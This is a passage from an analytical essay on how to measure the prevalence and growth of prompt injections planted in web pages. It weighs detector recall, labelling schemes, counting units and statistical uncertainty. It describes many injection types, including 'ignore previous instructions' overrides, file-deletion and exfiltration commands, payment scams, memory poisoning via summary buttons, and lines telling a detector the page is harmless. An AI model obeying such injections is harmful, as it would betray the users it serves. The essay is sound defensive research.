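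Google may still be partly right. Unit 42 reported that 85.2% of the cases in its telemetry relied on persuasion, such as a claim of authority, while split commands accounted for 1.8% and multilingual instructions for 2.1%. Unit 42 was able to detect elaborate disguises, since it found the scam page, but it saw few of them. It didn't explain how its detection works, so we can't tell how many others it missed.

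### How well language-model detectors perform

A detector that analyzes a page's meaning could find injections with unfamiliar wording. Chen and colleagues tested this with 9,175 pairs of pages that differed only in whether the injection was present. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, caught about 97% of the injections in the pages' source code but flagged 14% of the clean copies. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean copies but caught about 80% of the injections. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on source code is 6.5% if the refusals are excluded and 23.6% if they count as alarms.

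Recall in the wild is probably lower than these figures. An injection could enter the benchmark only if Perplexity's classifier or its text patterns had flagged the page and a majority of model votes had confirmed it. The benchmark therefore lacks attacks that evade detectors in general.

The models also caught fewer attacks when they read pages as Markdown, a simple text format, instead of source code. Detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that changed a model's role, altered its preferences or offered it tools, but by only 4 points for the classic "ignore previous instructions" attacks. The phrase search already favours these cruder attacks, and scanning simplified text may add to that bias.

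Clean pages in general are also easier to judge than the clean pages a phrase search returns, many of which discuss security. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on short English texts, including 872 harmless ones on security-related subjects from public collections. One detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless security texts. Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors themselves, and no alarm threshold for any of those three kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the security texts.

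When Shire and Kim added harmless lookalikes to the training data, the detectors almost stopped flagging the lookalikes that the pair had written for the test, but still flagged many from outside sources. Unfamiliar material could also lower recall. One detector caught nearly all attacks in other text but only 43.5% of those in text about code.

These tests were designed to provoke errors, and most of the detectors tested are much smaller than the Gemini models available to Google. But as a rough illustration, if a detector accepted a third of the 15,785 Common Crawl matches that reviewers rejected, about 30% of the matches it accepted would be false, even if it also recognised every real injection. A language model that reads injections may also obey them, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, so an attacker could include a line that tells the detector the page is harmless. For both reasons,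 the human review at the end of Google's pipeline matters a great deal, but Google didn't report how many cases its reviewers rejected.

### Estimating recall with planted test cases

The most direct way to estimate recall is to plant injections and see how many the scan finds. Researchers would insert them into copies of archived pages, mix these copies with the other pages, and run the full pipeline without telling the reviewers which pages they had altered. Recall is then the share of planted injections that the pipeline confirms. The test should use offline copies, because planting injections on live websites would expose real AI systems to them.

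Recall is most useful when researchers calculate it separately for each kind of injection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scan finds 190 of 200 planted English phrases, 60 of 200 in other languages and none of 200 encoded ones. The average of 42% would be misleading because it depends on the mixture the researchers chose to plant. The separate figures show which parts of the count are reliable. Repeating the test on each crawl would also show whether recall changes.

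This method is limited because researchers can plant only the injections they think of. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled thousands of them by how the text misleads a model, for example by imitating a trusted source or offering a reason to comply. They found that widely used benchmarks test only some of these mechanisms. In a public contest where participants could adapt their attacks, attackers favoured mechanisms the benchmarks underrepresent. A scan could therefore score well on test cases from a standard benchmark and still miss what determined attackers write.

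Real injections make better test cases than invented ones. Chen and colleagues kept the wording of 32,187 injections from live websites and rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy. Searching these pages for the 3,963 phrases would show how many injections a phrase search catches, and searching the clean copies would show how often it raises a false alarm. The estimated catch rate would be somewhat too high, because some of the pages were found by searching for text patterns.

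### Comparing two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed injections without planting any. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

Two independent lists of sites with injections can play the part of the two catches. If the first list has *a* sites, the second has *b*, and *m* sites are on both, then

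estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

The share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m* ÷ *b*, estimates the recall of the first.

Unit 42 published a list of 16 sites and Sewani a list of 10. Only one site is on both lists, the one with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. The formula therefore gives an estimate of 16 × 10 ÷ 1 = 160 sites, and a recall of 10% for Unit 42. These figures are nearly useless because they depend on a single shared site. A second shared site would have halved the estimate to 80, and with none the formula would have given no finite estimate.

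The estimate from the two companies' lists is certainly too low, because Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 2,042 hosts. The formula assumes that being on one list makes a site neither more nor less likely to be on the other. But both companies chose their sites as examples for a report, and analysts tend to choose striking cases, such as an attempt to steal $5,000. Forcepoint could also have already known about the site on both lists, because Unit 42 had published its list a month earlier.

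Two phrase searches would break this assumption even if the teams never spoke to each other, because both would mostly find the easy cases. Suppose that in the invented archive of 2,000 injections, each team finds a random 550 of the 1,000 crude ones and a random 50 of the 1,000 disguised ones. They would share about 305 injections, nearly all of them crude. The formula gives 600 × 600 ÷ 305, or about 1,180, which is 41% below the true number. The estimate will be far too high if the lists share almost nothing, as when one team searches web pages and the other searches emails.

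Both problems appear when we apply the formula to the data of Khodayari and colleagues. They found 285 hosts through Common Crawl, 1,700 through Censys and 155 through Shodan. These add up to 2,140, but the combined list has only 2,042, so at most 98 hosts can be in both Common Crawl and one of the other two. An overlap of 98 gives an estimate of about 5,400 hosts, and a smaller overlap would give a higher estimate. The estimate may be too high, since Common Crawl and the two scanning services reach different kinds of host. It also leaves out any host whose injections use other wordings, because the team searched all three sources for the same phrases.

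A better estimate would combine a phrase search with a list compiled by a different method, such as the detections of Perplexity's classifier. Outsiders can't currently match the two by website, because Khodayari and colleagues share domain names only with researchers they have vetted, and Chen and colleagues replaced the real addresses with fictional ones. Both teams preserved the wording of the injections, so outsiders could compare the text instead, but that would estimate the number of different wordings, not the number of sites that use them.

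## Which injections count as malicious

Google's 32% figure describes one category of injections. That category can grow because people plant more injections of that kind, or because reviewers assign more of what they find to it. Its size also depends on how it is defined. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, about 1%, 11% or 68% are malicious, depending on which objectives count as malicious.

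### Three labelling schemes

Google sorted its injections into six groups and labeled only two of them, exfiltration and destruction, "malicious". Khodayari and colleagues derived their categories from the data by using software to group injections with similar meanings. Two researchers then labeled each group with one or more objectives. They call three of the six resulting objectives offensive and two defensive. The sixth, "underspecified", covers text that clearly overrides earlier instructions but has no clear purpose. Unit 42 ranked its cases by severity.

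| | Google | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Pranks, helpful guidance, search promotion, deterring AI agents, exfiltration, destruction | System disruption, reputation manipulation, data exfiltration, data protection, AI bot identification, generic override | Low, medium, high and critical severity, each covering several intents |
| Hostile categories | Exfiltration and destruction | The first three | No single dividing line, but "low" covers playful, protective and non-malicious texts |
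| Basis for the label | Intent, as Gemini and then human reviewers judged it | Apparent objective, with several labels allowed | Apparent intent, ranked by the harm a successful attack would do |
| Published figures | Growth of the malicious category | Injections, pages and hosts for each objective | Percentages for the most common intents |

Unit 42 rates severity by intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed, so a "critical" injection may have done no damage. Medium covers attempts to bias a judgement, such as a hiring decision, when no money is at stake. High covers scams and unauthorised payments, and critical covers attacks on data, computers or a model's confidential instructions.

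Journalists have differed on which injections count as malicious, even when covering the same report. SecurityWeek listed search promotion and deterrence separately from the malicious attacks in Google's scan, while Help Net Security did not.

### How the definition changes the count

Google's two malicious groups roughly correspond to data exfiltration and command injection in the academic study. In that study, command injection is a subcategory of system disruption that covers texts containing something like a database or operating-system command.

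| What counts as malicious | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 0.1% |
| Data exfiltration and command injection | At most 170 | 1.1% |
| The same, plus reputation manipulation | At most 1,691 | 11.0% |
| All offensive objectives | 8,894 to 10,428 | 58% to 68% |

One injection can have several labels, so the table gives only upper and lower limits on the number of offensive injections. The counts for the six objectives add up to 20,249, which is 4,862 more than the total number of injections. The counts for the three offensive objectives add up to 10,428, but the true number of offensive injections is lower if any injection has two offensive labels. It can't be below 8,894, the count for system disruption alone.

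Most of the jump from 11% to 68% comes from what the team calls garbage injection. These 8,469 texts are meant to make an AI system produce random numbers, repeat nonsense or write until it runs out of room. Many seem to come from site owners who want to keep their content away from AI companies, so the same text can be both an attack and a defense.

The published totals show that, on many hosts, a single injection has more than one label. Khodayari and colleagues found system disruption on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617 hosts must have both. Only 653 hosts have more than one injection, so a single injection has both labels on at least 1,617 − 653 = 964 hosts. If we exclude every injection that also has a defensive or underspecified label, the offensive share could be as low as 36%.

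Site operators planted 78.4% of the injections in the combined data, and many of these are plainly defensive. Instructions against reusing personal information appear on 1,501 hosts. Copyright instructions are nearly as numerous but appear on only 357 hosts, which the team thinks reflects larger publishers. Another 3,096 injections are meant to expose AI systems, usually by getting them to include a telltale phrase in a form or a forum post. On 18 hosts the team found honeypots, which are designed to get an agent to do something revealing, such as contact an outside server. One contains an instruction to send the name of the agent's model and the answer to a sum. A reviewer who looked only at the requested action could mistake this for data theft.

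Malicious injections seem to make up a far larger share of Unit 42's data. The four named intents that it rates high or critical in severity account for 38% of cases, and another 24.8% are "others" of unstated severity. Unit 42 gives two figures for attempts to get past content moderation, 9.5% and 5.5%. The 38% total includes the 9.5% figure, because with 5.5% the whole chart would add up to only 95.5%.

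### Borderline cases

In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, the blogger Bailey describes a hidden line he adds to his posts, telling language models to print "cabbage" a hundred thousand times. He wanted to protect his writing from companies that copy it without permission, and he didn't trust robots.txt to stop them. He also hoped the task would cost them money and perhaps crash the model.

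Unit 42 found a version with five million cabbages on his site and rated it low severity, as a minor waste of resources. Khodayari and colleagues list the same sentence as an example of system disruption, which makes it offensive. Google would probably have classified it as deterrence, as it did with the page that never stops loading. Sewani counts denial-of-service attacks on AI systems among Forcepoint's findings and might have counted this as one.

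Such lines can also spread by imitation. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, a commentary on Bailey's post, Bell wrote that the web-development site Piccalilli would probably start doing similar things. If many sites did the same, Khodayari and colleagues' count of offensive injections would rise, while Google's count of malicious ones would stay the same.

The schemes disagree even more about companies that promote themselves to AI assistants. One of Google's examples, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, tells an AI to call an estate agency the best in Delaware and Maryland. Google didn't call this malicious. Khodayari and colleagues class such promotion as reputation manipulation, an offensive objective. Unit 42 rated a spa's demand for a glowing review as medium severity, but promotion of a site impersonating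 a betting platform as high, because that site was a scam. A reviewer applying Unit 42's scheme therefore has to investigate the business as well as read the injection.

Microsoft (2026) calls self-promotion an attack when it targets an assistant's memory. It found 31 companies in 14 industries hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, using more than 50 different prompts. Clicking a button gives the assistant an instruction meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source in later conversations. A user who clicks for a summary hasn't agreed to biased recommendations afterwards, though many of these companies may think of the practice as marketing.

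Researchers give commands to delete files the harshest labels, even when the commands look like jokes. Google puts them in its malicious category, Unit 42 rates them critical, and Khodayari and colleagues call them offensive. Yet Google thought most of the injections it found, including its own example of exfiltration, were experiments or pranks. Its malicious category therefore groups injections by the action requested, regardless of intent, so a 32% rise in this category could include an increase in dangerous jokes.

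In one of Unit 42's cases, a web page contains an instruction for AI systems to stop scraping it, followed by a command to erase the whole file system and another that overloads a computer by repeatedly copying itself. Unit 42 rated the case critical, although its definition of low severity includes protective intent. It therefore gave the potential damage more weight than the page's apparent protective purpose.

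Both job applicants and employers use injections in hiring. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 that promote a candidate, for example by telling the screening software to give a perfect score, and they class these as offensive. One also tells the software to deduct points from every other applicant. Unit 42 rates this kind of manipulation as medium severity. Google has no category for it, and the nearest is search promotion, which Google doesn't consider malicious. Employers put injections in job adverts to reveal which applications were written by AI, and Khodayari and colleagues class these as defensive.

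Attempts to steal money don't fit well into two of the schemes. Unauthorised transactions, including the attempt to send $5,000 through PayPal, make up 6.2% of Unit 42's cases. They are neither exfiltration nor destruction, the types in Google's malicious category, and none of the six academic objectives is about payments. Google said only that most of its injections fell into its six groups, so it may have counted some payment attempts as malicious without mentioning them. If it didn't, its malicious category leaves out injections with one of the clearest criminal motives.

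### Why data destruction is 14.2% in one study and command injection 1% in another

Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its cases as data destruction, while command injection makes up 1.0% of the academic collection. The categories differ. Unit 42 counted a hidden comment that told an AI, in plain English, to delete its database. Khodayari and colleagues may have put such requests in a separate subcategory, model self-modification. Including its 263 injections would raise the academic share to at most 2.7%.

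The studies also divide by different totals. Excluding injections in HTTP headers, which Unit 42 doesn't list, leaves 7,500 academic cases and raises the malicious share to at most 5.6%. Counting websites instead of injections raises it again. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in the page content of 403 hosts. They found command injection on 24 hosts and self-modification on 28. If these are all different hosts and none of these injections is in a header, the share is 52 of 403, or 12.9%.

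Nearly the whole gap could therefore come from definitions and counting, but we can't confirm this without knowing what Unit 42 was counting. Unit 42 also didn't explain how it counted cases with two intents. At least two of its example cases have two, yet its percentages add up to roughly 100%.

The results may also differ partly because the two teams actually saw different injections, since the academic phrase search would miss a destructive command that contained none of its phrases. The 14.2% figure may also be based on very few cases, since the percentage alone doesn't show whether it was 14 out of about 100 or 1,400 out of about 10,000.

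### Can reviewers read intent from the text?

All three teams describe their labels in terms of intent or purpose, but for most injections they had only the text and the page around it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) explains how little can be decided from these. It describes injections along nine dimensions, none of which is malice. Only three depend mainly on the injected text: whether the attack is split across several inputs, whether a person could understand it without decoding it, and whether it takes effect only under a stated condition. Assessing the other six requires knowledge of the user's task or the AI system.

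In one of their examples, a document asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is only content if the user wanted a summary. Someone scanning an archive can't tell which it is, because the archive doesn't show what the user asked for.

A reviewer can usually tell from an injection's text what action it requests. The possible harm depends on which AI system reads it, and identifying the author's motive usually requires other evidence. Bailey explained his motive publicly, but few authors do, and even his explanation supports both a defensive label and an offensive one. Unit 42 gave a high severity rating to a page that tells an agent to buy running shoes immediately or fail a test. The page could belong to a thief who invented the test to pressure the agent, or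 to a researcher running a real one.

Chang and colleagues also separate what an injection is designed to do from what an AI system does in response, so the label stays the same when the system behaves differently from one run to the next. Measuring a trend requires the same separation, because if reviewers called an injection malicious only when current models obeyed it, the count would change with each new generation of models even if the injections on the web stayed the same.

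### Small categories are sensitive to labelling

None of the three teams reported how often its reviewers agreed on these labels. Khodayari and colleagues again cross-checked 200 random entries from each reviewer. Google didn't say how many people judged each case, and Unit 42 didn't describe how it assigned labels.

A simple agreement rate would reveal little about a rare category anyway. If two reviewers each label 1% of injections as malicious and never choose the same ones, they still agree on 98% of the collection, because they agree about everything that neither of them chose. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

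kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. The observed agreement of 0.98 gives a kappa of about −0.01, so the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance.

Random samples also contain too few of the cases that matter. If exfiltration and command injection make up 1.1% of injections, a random sample of 200 would contain about two on average, with an 11% chance of containing none. To test agreement on such a category, reviewers would have to double-check every case in it and many that narrowly missed it.

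When a category is narrow, small changes in judgement can look like growth. The narrow category in the academic data has at most 170 injections, so a 32% increase would add 54. Reviewers could produce that increase by moving about one in every 280 of the 15,217 other injections into the category, with no change in the total. If the same 54 moved into the broad offensive category instead, it would grow by at most 0.6%.

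Google's malicious category may be larger or smaller than 170, but either way, a new version of Gemini, a reworded instruction or a more cautious reviewer could have moved a few borderline jokes into it between scans. Google didn't say whether it classified all the snapshots with the same model and rules. It could have avoided inconsistent labeling between scans by mixing the injections from all the months, hiding their dates, and having two people label each one.

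### Broad and narrow definitions

The main reason to define malicious injections broadly is that an injection can harm the user whatever its author intended. According to Slashdot, one page in Google's scan contained an instruction for AI systems to respond only with a children's story about a flying squid. A user who asked what the page said would get no useful answer, even if the page's owner only wanted to resist scrapers. A file-deleting command written as a joke can destroy as much as a serious one. Broad categories also contain enough cases that a few classification mistakes hardly matter, and reviewers don't have to guess at motives.

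But a broad count is a poor measure of whether criminals are adopting prompt injection, because much of what it adds is site owners resisting automated copying. Companies already offer other tools for this purpose. Schneier, in *AI Data Poisoning*, describes a Cloudflare feature that leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of irrelevant AI-generated pages to waste their computing resources. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* reports that a small but growing number of publishers and online shops are interested in similar methods. These decoys aren't prompt injection, but an owner who plants a request for random numbers has much the same aim. If thousands of publishers did so next year, a broad count would rise sharply even if no more criminals were using prompt injection.

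A narrow definition is therefore better for tracking attacks, but it should include theft of money and attempts to get scams past AI reviewers as well as data theft and destruction. Whoever classifies an injection can usually identify all of these from its text and the page. They should separately record who planted it and any evidence of why, so that a prank can be distinguished from a theft attempt with the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues have published their injection texts labelled by objective, so anyone can recount them under a different definition and replace the limits above with exact numbers.

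## What to count: injections, pages, websites or templates

Researchers who agree on which injections are malicious can still report very different totals, because one team may count injections and another websites. Khodayari and colleagues published four counts of the same collection:

| Source | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 | 283 |
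| Censys | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 | 99 |
| Shodan | 541 | 178 | 155 | 18 |
| All three | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 | 363 |

A template is a wording that recurs with only small parts changed. To find templates, the team lowercased the text, removed punctuation, replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, and grouped injections whose main words overlapped by more than 75%. A request for a story about a tiger and one for a story about a unicorn therefore belong to the same template. A stricter threshold would have split some groups into more templates.

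Counts of injections and pages are fairly close, because 83% of the affected pages have just one injection. Counts of pages and hosts differ much more. Common Crawl supplied 78% of the injections but only 14% of the hosts.

### A few websites and wordings dominate

54 of the 363 templates account for 95% of the injections, while 144 templates occur only once. Some of the common templates appear on hundreds of websites and others on one or two.

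| What the injection asks for | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Treat this page as the authoritative source | 541 | 540 | 1 |

The instruction to repeat a fixed text appears on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the study. The instruction to send users elsewhere was injected more often, 1,262 times, but always on the same host, at about three and a half injections per affected page.

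Six of the ten templates with the most pages each occur on five hosts or fewer. Together they make up 5,455 injections on at most 11 hosts, so about half a percent of the hosts have 35% of the injections. Most hosts (1,389, or 68%) have exactly one injection. The team also reported that 16 hosts have more than 100 each, and its published ranges imply that these 16 have between 44% and 72% of all injections.

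The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Demands that AI systems cite a page outnumber demands for positive reviews by 542 to 502, but the citation demands are on 2 hosts and the review demands on 85. One host seems to account for all but one of the citation demands, so its owner could remove nearly all of them by deleting a line. Comments and other user posts supply 1.8% of the injections in Common Crawl, but they account for 81 of its 285 affected hosts, or 28%.

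### When to count pages and when to count hosts

Khodayari and colleagues argue that the better unit to count depends on who wrote the injection. In Common Crawl, site operators planted injections on 7,491 pages across 179 hosts, an average of 42 pages per host. An operator can add an injection to every page by changing one setting, so the number of hosts is closer to the number of people who decided to plant one.

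On a job board or marketplace, many independent people publish under one host name. The study found 2,058 affected pages on 25 such hosts. Counting hosts would treat all the employers and sellers on a platform as one, so pages are the better unit there. Counting pages is still approximate, since one employer can paste the same line into fifty adverts. If the platform shows who placed each advert, researchers can count advertisers instead.

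The number of pages with injections can rise sharply while the number of hosts stays the same. In an invented example, a November crawl finds injections on 1,000 pages across 100 hosts, including the contact page of a large shop. In December the shop's owner moves the injection into the site's footer, and the February crawl finds it on 321 of the shop's pages. The total rises 32% to 1,320 pages on the same 100 hosts, although nobody has started or stopped planting injections.

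In March the owner moves the line back to the contact page, while 50 other people each plant an injection on one page of their own website. The number of pages with an injection falls by about 20%, from 1,320 to 1,050, although the number of hosts rises by half. The crawler can cause similar changes by collecting more or fewer pages from a large site.

Google's 32% increase could have happened this way. Google didn't say what unit it used, but it may well have counted pages, since it wrote of "detections" and its first filter picked out candidate pages. In the academic data, a 32% rise in data exfiltration and command injection would mean 54 more injections but at most 11 more hosts, since at most 34 hosts have either type. One website owner could add 54 injections with a single edit, while 11 new hosts would usually involve several people.

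### Why hosts and templates don't equal attackers

Counting hosts exaggerates the number of people involved when one decision changes many websites. This seems to have happened with the wording that Khodayari and colleagues found in 1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts, which could come from a single operator or shared software. They also found 1,022 injections in a header field called X-LLM, on 1,017 hosts. The two sets of figures are so close that they probably describe nearly the same injections. If so, about a thousand websites use the same words in the same unusual field, which is very unlikely if their owners acted independently.

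Companies already control other messages to AI crawlers, such as robots.txt rules, on many websites at once. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how websites deal with these crawlers, reproduces the lines that the website builder Squarespace adds to a customer's robots.txt when the customer turns off one option. It also lists websites that explicitly allow OpenAI's crawler. Vox Media's own site and three of its sports blogs first did so in the same Common Crawl snapshot in 2024, so one company's decision probably changed all four.

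A single company can put the same text on far more websites. Cloudflare (2025), which handles traffic for many websites, said that more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt to refuse AI training. According to its documentation, websites on its free plan that have no robots.txt also show crawlers the company's policy text, unless they use the managed version. None of this text is prompt injection, but if such a company added an instruction to AI systems to its default text, a scan could find a great many new hosts after that one decision.

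Shared wording is also weak evidence of a common author, because site owners may copy a line they have seen elsewhere. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, thinks that templates shared across several domains suggest organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues documented far more sharing but wrote that their data don't show coordination, though they did think that prompt injection was becoming routine.

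A template count is most useful for tracking new wordings. Copying barely raises it, because another thousand websites could adopt an existing line without adding a template. It can also overstate the number of authors, since one person can write the same command in several ways.

Where publishing requires an account, researchers can directly measure how much malicious content comes from a few accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) covers 703 malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents, from the public repository ClawHub. Two accounts published 569 of them, or 81%. If those two accounts had appeared between two scans, the total would have risen from 134 to 703, more than fivefold. The author of a web page is rarely so easy to identify, but researchers can group hosts that share registration details, server addresses or analytics codes.

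### Why the age of injections doesn't give a growth rate

We can't tell from two totals how many injections people added and removed between the counts. The Internet Archive copies that Khodayari and colleagues checked, each from within a week of its target date, aren't enough on their own to work this out either.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies with an injection | Share |
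|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 | 65.8% |

The last row is not a reliable measure of yearly growth because it leaves out pages whose injections had disappeared before October 2025. If 65.8% of the remaining pages already had an injection a year earlier, the apparent growth in their number is 52% (1 ÷ 0.658 = 1.52). Applying that figure to all pages with injections would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

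The correct calculation uses the pages that had an injection at both dates. Their number is a share of the earlier stock and also a share of the later one:

earlier stock × share that survived = later stock × share already there

Rearranging this gives the growth factor:

later stock ÷ earlier stock = share that survived ÷ share already there

The team measured only the share of pages with injections that already had one a year earlier, 0.658, which is consistent with either growth or decline. Suppose that 1,000 pages had injections in October 2024. If all of them kept their injections and 520 other pages gained one, the total grew by 52% to 1,520 pages, of which 1,000 (65.8%) already had an injection a year earlier. If owners cleaned or deleted 400 of the original pages and 312 others gained an injection, the total shrank by 9% to 912 pages, of which 600 (again 65.8%) already had one.

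The 52% is therefore a maximum, reached only if nobody removed anything. The stock grew only if more than 65.8% of the earlier pages kept their injections.

Even the ceiling is uncertain, because 1,056 of the 9,676 pages had no archived copy from a year earlier. The team thinks most of these pages were new or short-lived. If none of the 1,056 had an injection a year earlier, the ceiling rises to 71%, and if all of them did, it falls to 44%.

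One template could account for much of the apparent burst of new injections in the spring and early summer of 2025. Roughly 7% of the pages in the table gained their injection in the three months before October, 16% in the three months before that, and 12% in the preceding six months. The story-writing template covers 1,463 pages on two hosts, enough to make up most of the 16%. The team reported persistence only by page, so we can't tell how many websites were involved.

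Any single crawl makes injections look more durable than they are. Suppose that every month people plant ten injections that last a year and ten that last a month. After a year, the web would hold about 120 long-lasting injections and 10 short-lived ones. About 92% of the injections in a crawl would then be long-lasting, although only half of those planted are. Scam pages that disappear within days would be especially easy to miss.

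Common Crawl's selection of websites probably adds to this effect. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) fits a model to crawls from 2020 to 2025 and estimates that about 40% of the domains available to the crawler form a persistent core. In the model, every crawl includes the whole core but only some of the other domains, so the core makes up more than 40% of any one crawl.

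### What had disappeared by January 2026

A later visit by Khodayari and colleagues suggests much faster turnover. In January 2026, they could no longer find 1,583 (34%) of the 4,608 injections in HTML elements. The missing injections had been on 1,243 pages across 95 hosts.

The loss of 34% of injections in about three months is compatible with the 93.1% in the table, which is the share of affected pages that already had an injection three months earlier. If both figures applied to the same pages over the same period, the growth factor would be 0.66 ÷ 0.931, or 0.71, and the number of affected pages would have shrunk by 29%.

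The two figures don't apply to the same pages. The January check left out HTTP headers, which operators may leave in a server's settings for years, and it included pages from Censys and Shodan. It also covered a later period. The two figures are therefore not evidence that injections were vanishing from the web.

The team calls the missing cases ambiguous because some websites may have hidden the injection from its automated browser. It didn't report how many cases were hidden this way and how many came from expired listings, changed forms or deleted text. The true share of removals could be well below 34%, or as high as 36% if the 86 injections on pages that wouldn't load had also disappeared.

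### Following a panel and drawing a fresh sample

Researchers can measure removals with a fixed panel, which means checking the same pages at every date. They would list every page with a confirmed injection in November, revisit all of them in February, and record whether each injection was present, absent or impossible to check. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) similarly used archived copies to track websites' robots.txt files and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024. Following the same websites over time can show which ones drop restrictions as well as which add them.

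The researchers should fetch the panel's pages directly, because a page that is missing from the next crawl may still be online. Paris and colleagues separate these possibilities with a formula, which in its simplest form is

share that reappears = coverage × survival^*n*

Coverage is the share of existing pages that each crawl collects, and survival is the share of pages that still exist at the next crawl. If coverage is 50% and survival is 90%, 45% of the pages in one crawl reappear in the next. Counting every missing page as deleted would give a loss of 55%, when only 10% were deleted. In the third crawl, 40.5% of the original pages reappear. Coverage halves both figures, so dividing 40.5 by 45 gives the survival rate of 90%.

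A panel misses injections on pages outside it and becomes less representative of the current web over time. To find new cases, researchers need to take a fresh sample from each crawl and search it with the same method. They should then look for an earlier copy of each page with an injection, because a page that is new to the crawl may have had its injection for years. This approach will still miss injections that people add and remove between two scans, so frequent scans are better.

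The fresh sample needn't always be a whole crawl. Each crawl comes in 100 randomised segments, and Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, ranks them by how closely their mix of file types matches the full crawl's, so that researchers can use the most representative ones. One segment of the February 2026 crawl has about 21 million pages. At eight affected pages per million, it would contain about 170 pages with injections, but only about two with data exfiltration or command injection, so a study of malicious injections would need most or all of the crawl.

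Researchers should report results from both the panel and the fresh sample by host. Suppose that 100 hosts had malicious injections in November. In February, 70 still have them, 20 have removed them and 10 don't respond, while a fresh search of the whole crawl finds 45 hosts that have started since November. The total is then between 115 and 125, a rise of 15% to 25%, and the 45 new hosts show how much planting took place. On job boards and other shared platforms, a separate count of pages or advertisers would avoid treating independent contributors as one. Listing the largest hosts separately would also show when a single website accounts for most of a change in the number of pages.

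## How a growth rate is computed, and how uncertain the 32% is

To compare two scans, we divide each count by the number of pages searched, then divide the later rate by the earlier one. The result is called the rate ratio:

rate ratio = (later count ÷ later pages) ÷ (earlier count ÷ earlier pages)

A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.32 means a rise of 32%. Suppose a team searched all of Common Crawl's November 2025 and February 2026 crawls and found 100 malicious injections in the first and 132 in the second. November's crawl had 2.29 billion pages, so the rate was 43.7 injections per billion pages. February's had 2.1 billion, so the rate was 62.9. The count rose by 32%, but the rate rose by 44% because the February crawl was smaller.

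If Google's 32% was a rise in the rate per page and its team searched whole crawls, the count rose by only 21%. Dividing the count by the number of hosts would hardly change the growth rate, because the two crawls have almost the same number of hosts.

### How much a count varies by chance

The counts depend partly on chance, even though the team scanned a whole archive and counted everything its detector found. Google concluded from them that interest in the attack was growing, but the archive is only a partial record of what people plant. Luck partly determines which pages the crawler collects and whether a handful of people happen to publish an injection that month. A second crawl in the same month would have produced a different count.

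If cases occur independently, a count typically varies by about its square root. A count of 25 varies by about 5, which is 20% of it, and a count of 100 by about 10, which is 10%. A ratio combines the uncertainty of both counts. When the two scans cover equal numbers of pages, the ratio for an earlier count *a* and a later count *b* is simply *b* ÷ *a*, and its approximate 95% interval is

exp( ln(*b* ÷ *a*) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*) )

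The logarithm, ln, puts a doubling and a halving at equal distances from no change, and exp converts the result back into a ratio. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. If we repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true ratio.

For a rise from 25 cases to 33, ln(1.32) is 0.278 and the square root of 1/25 + 1/33 is 0.265. Multiplying 0.265 by 1.96 gives 0.520, so the logarithm of the true ratio probably lies between −0.242 and 0.797. Converting back gives a ratio between 0.79 and 2.22, so malicious injections could have fallen by about a fifth or more than doubled.

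The same 32% is far more informative when the counts are larger:

| Earlier count | Later count | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 0.79 to 2.22 | −21% to +122% |
| 100 | 132 | 1.02 to 1.71 | +2% to +71% |
| 1,000 | 1,320 | 1.22 to 1.43 | +22% to +43% |

The interval excludes a ratio of 1 only if the earlier scan found at least 88 cases. If the true rate stayed constant and scans found 25 cases on average, the later count would be at least 32% higher than the earlier one about one time in six. With an average of 100 cases, this would happen about one time in 40.

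### Cases that come and go together

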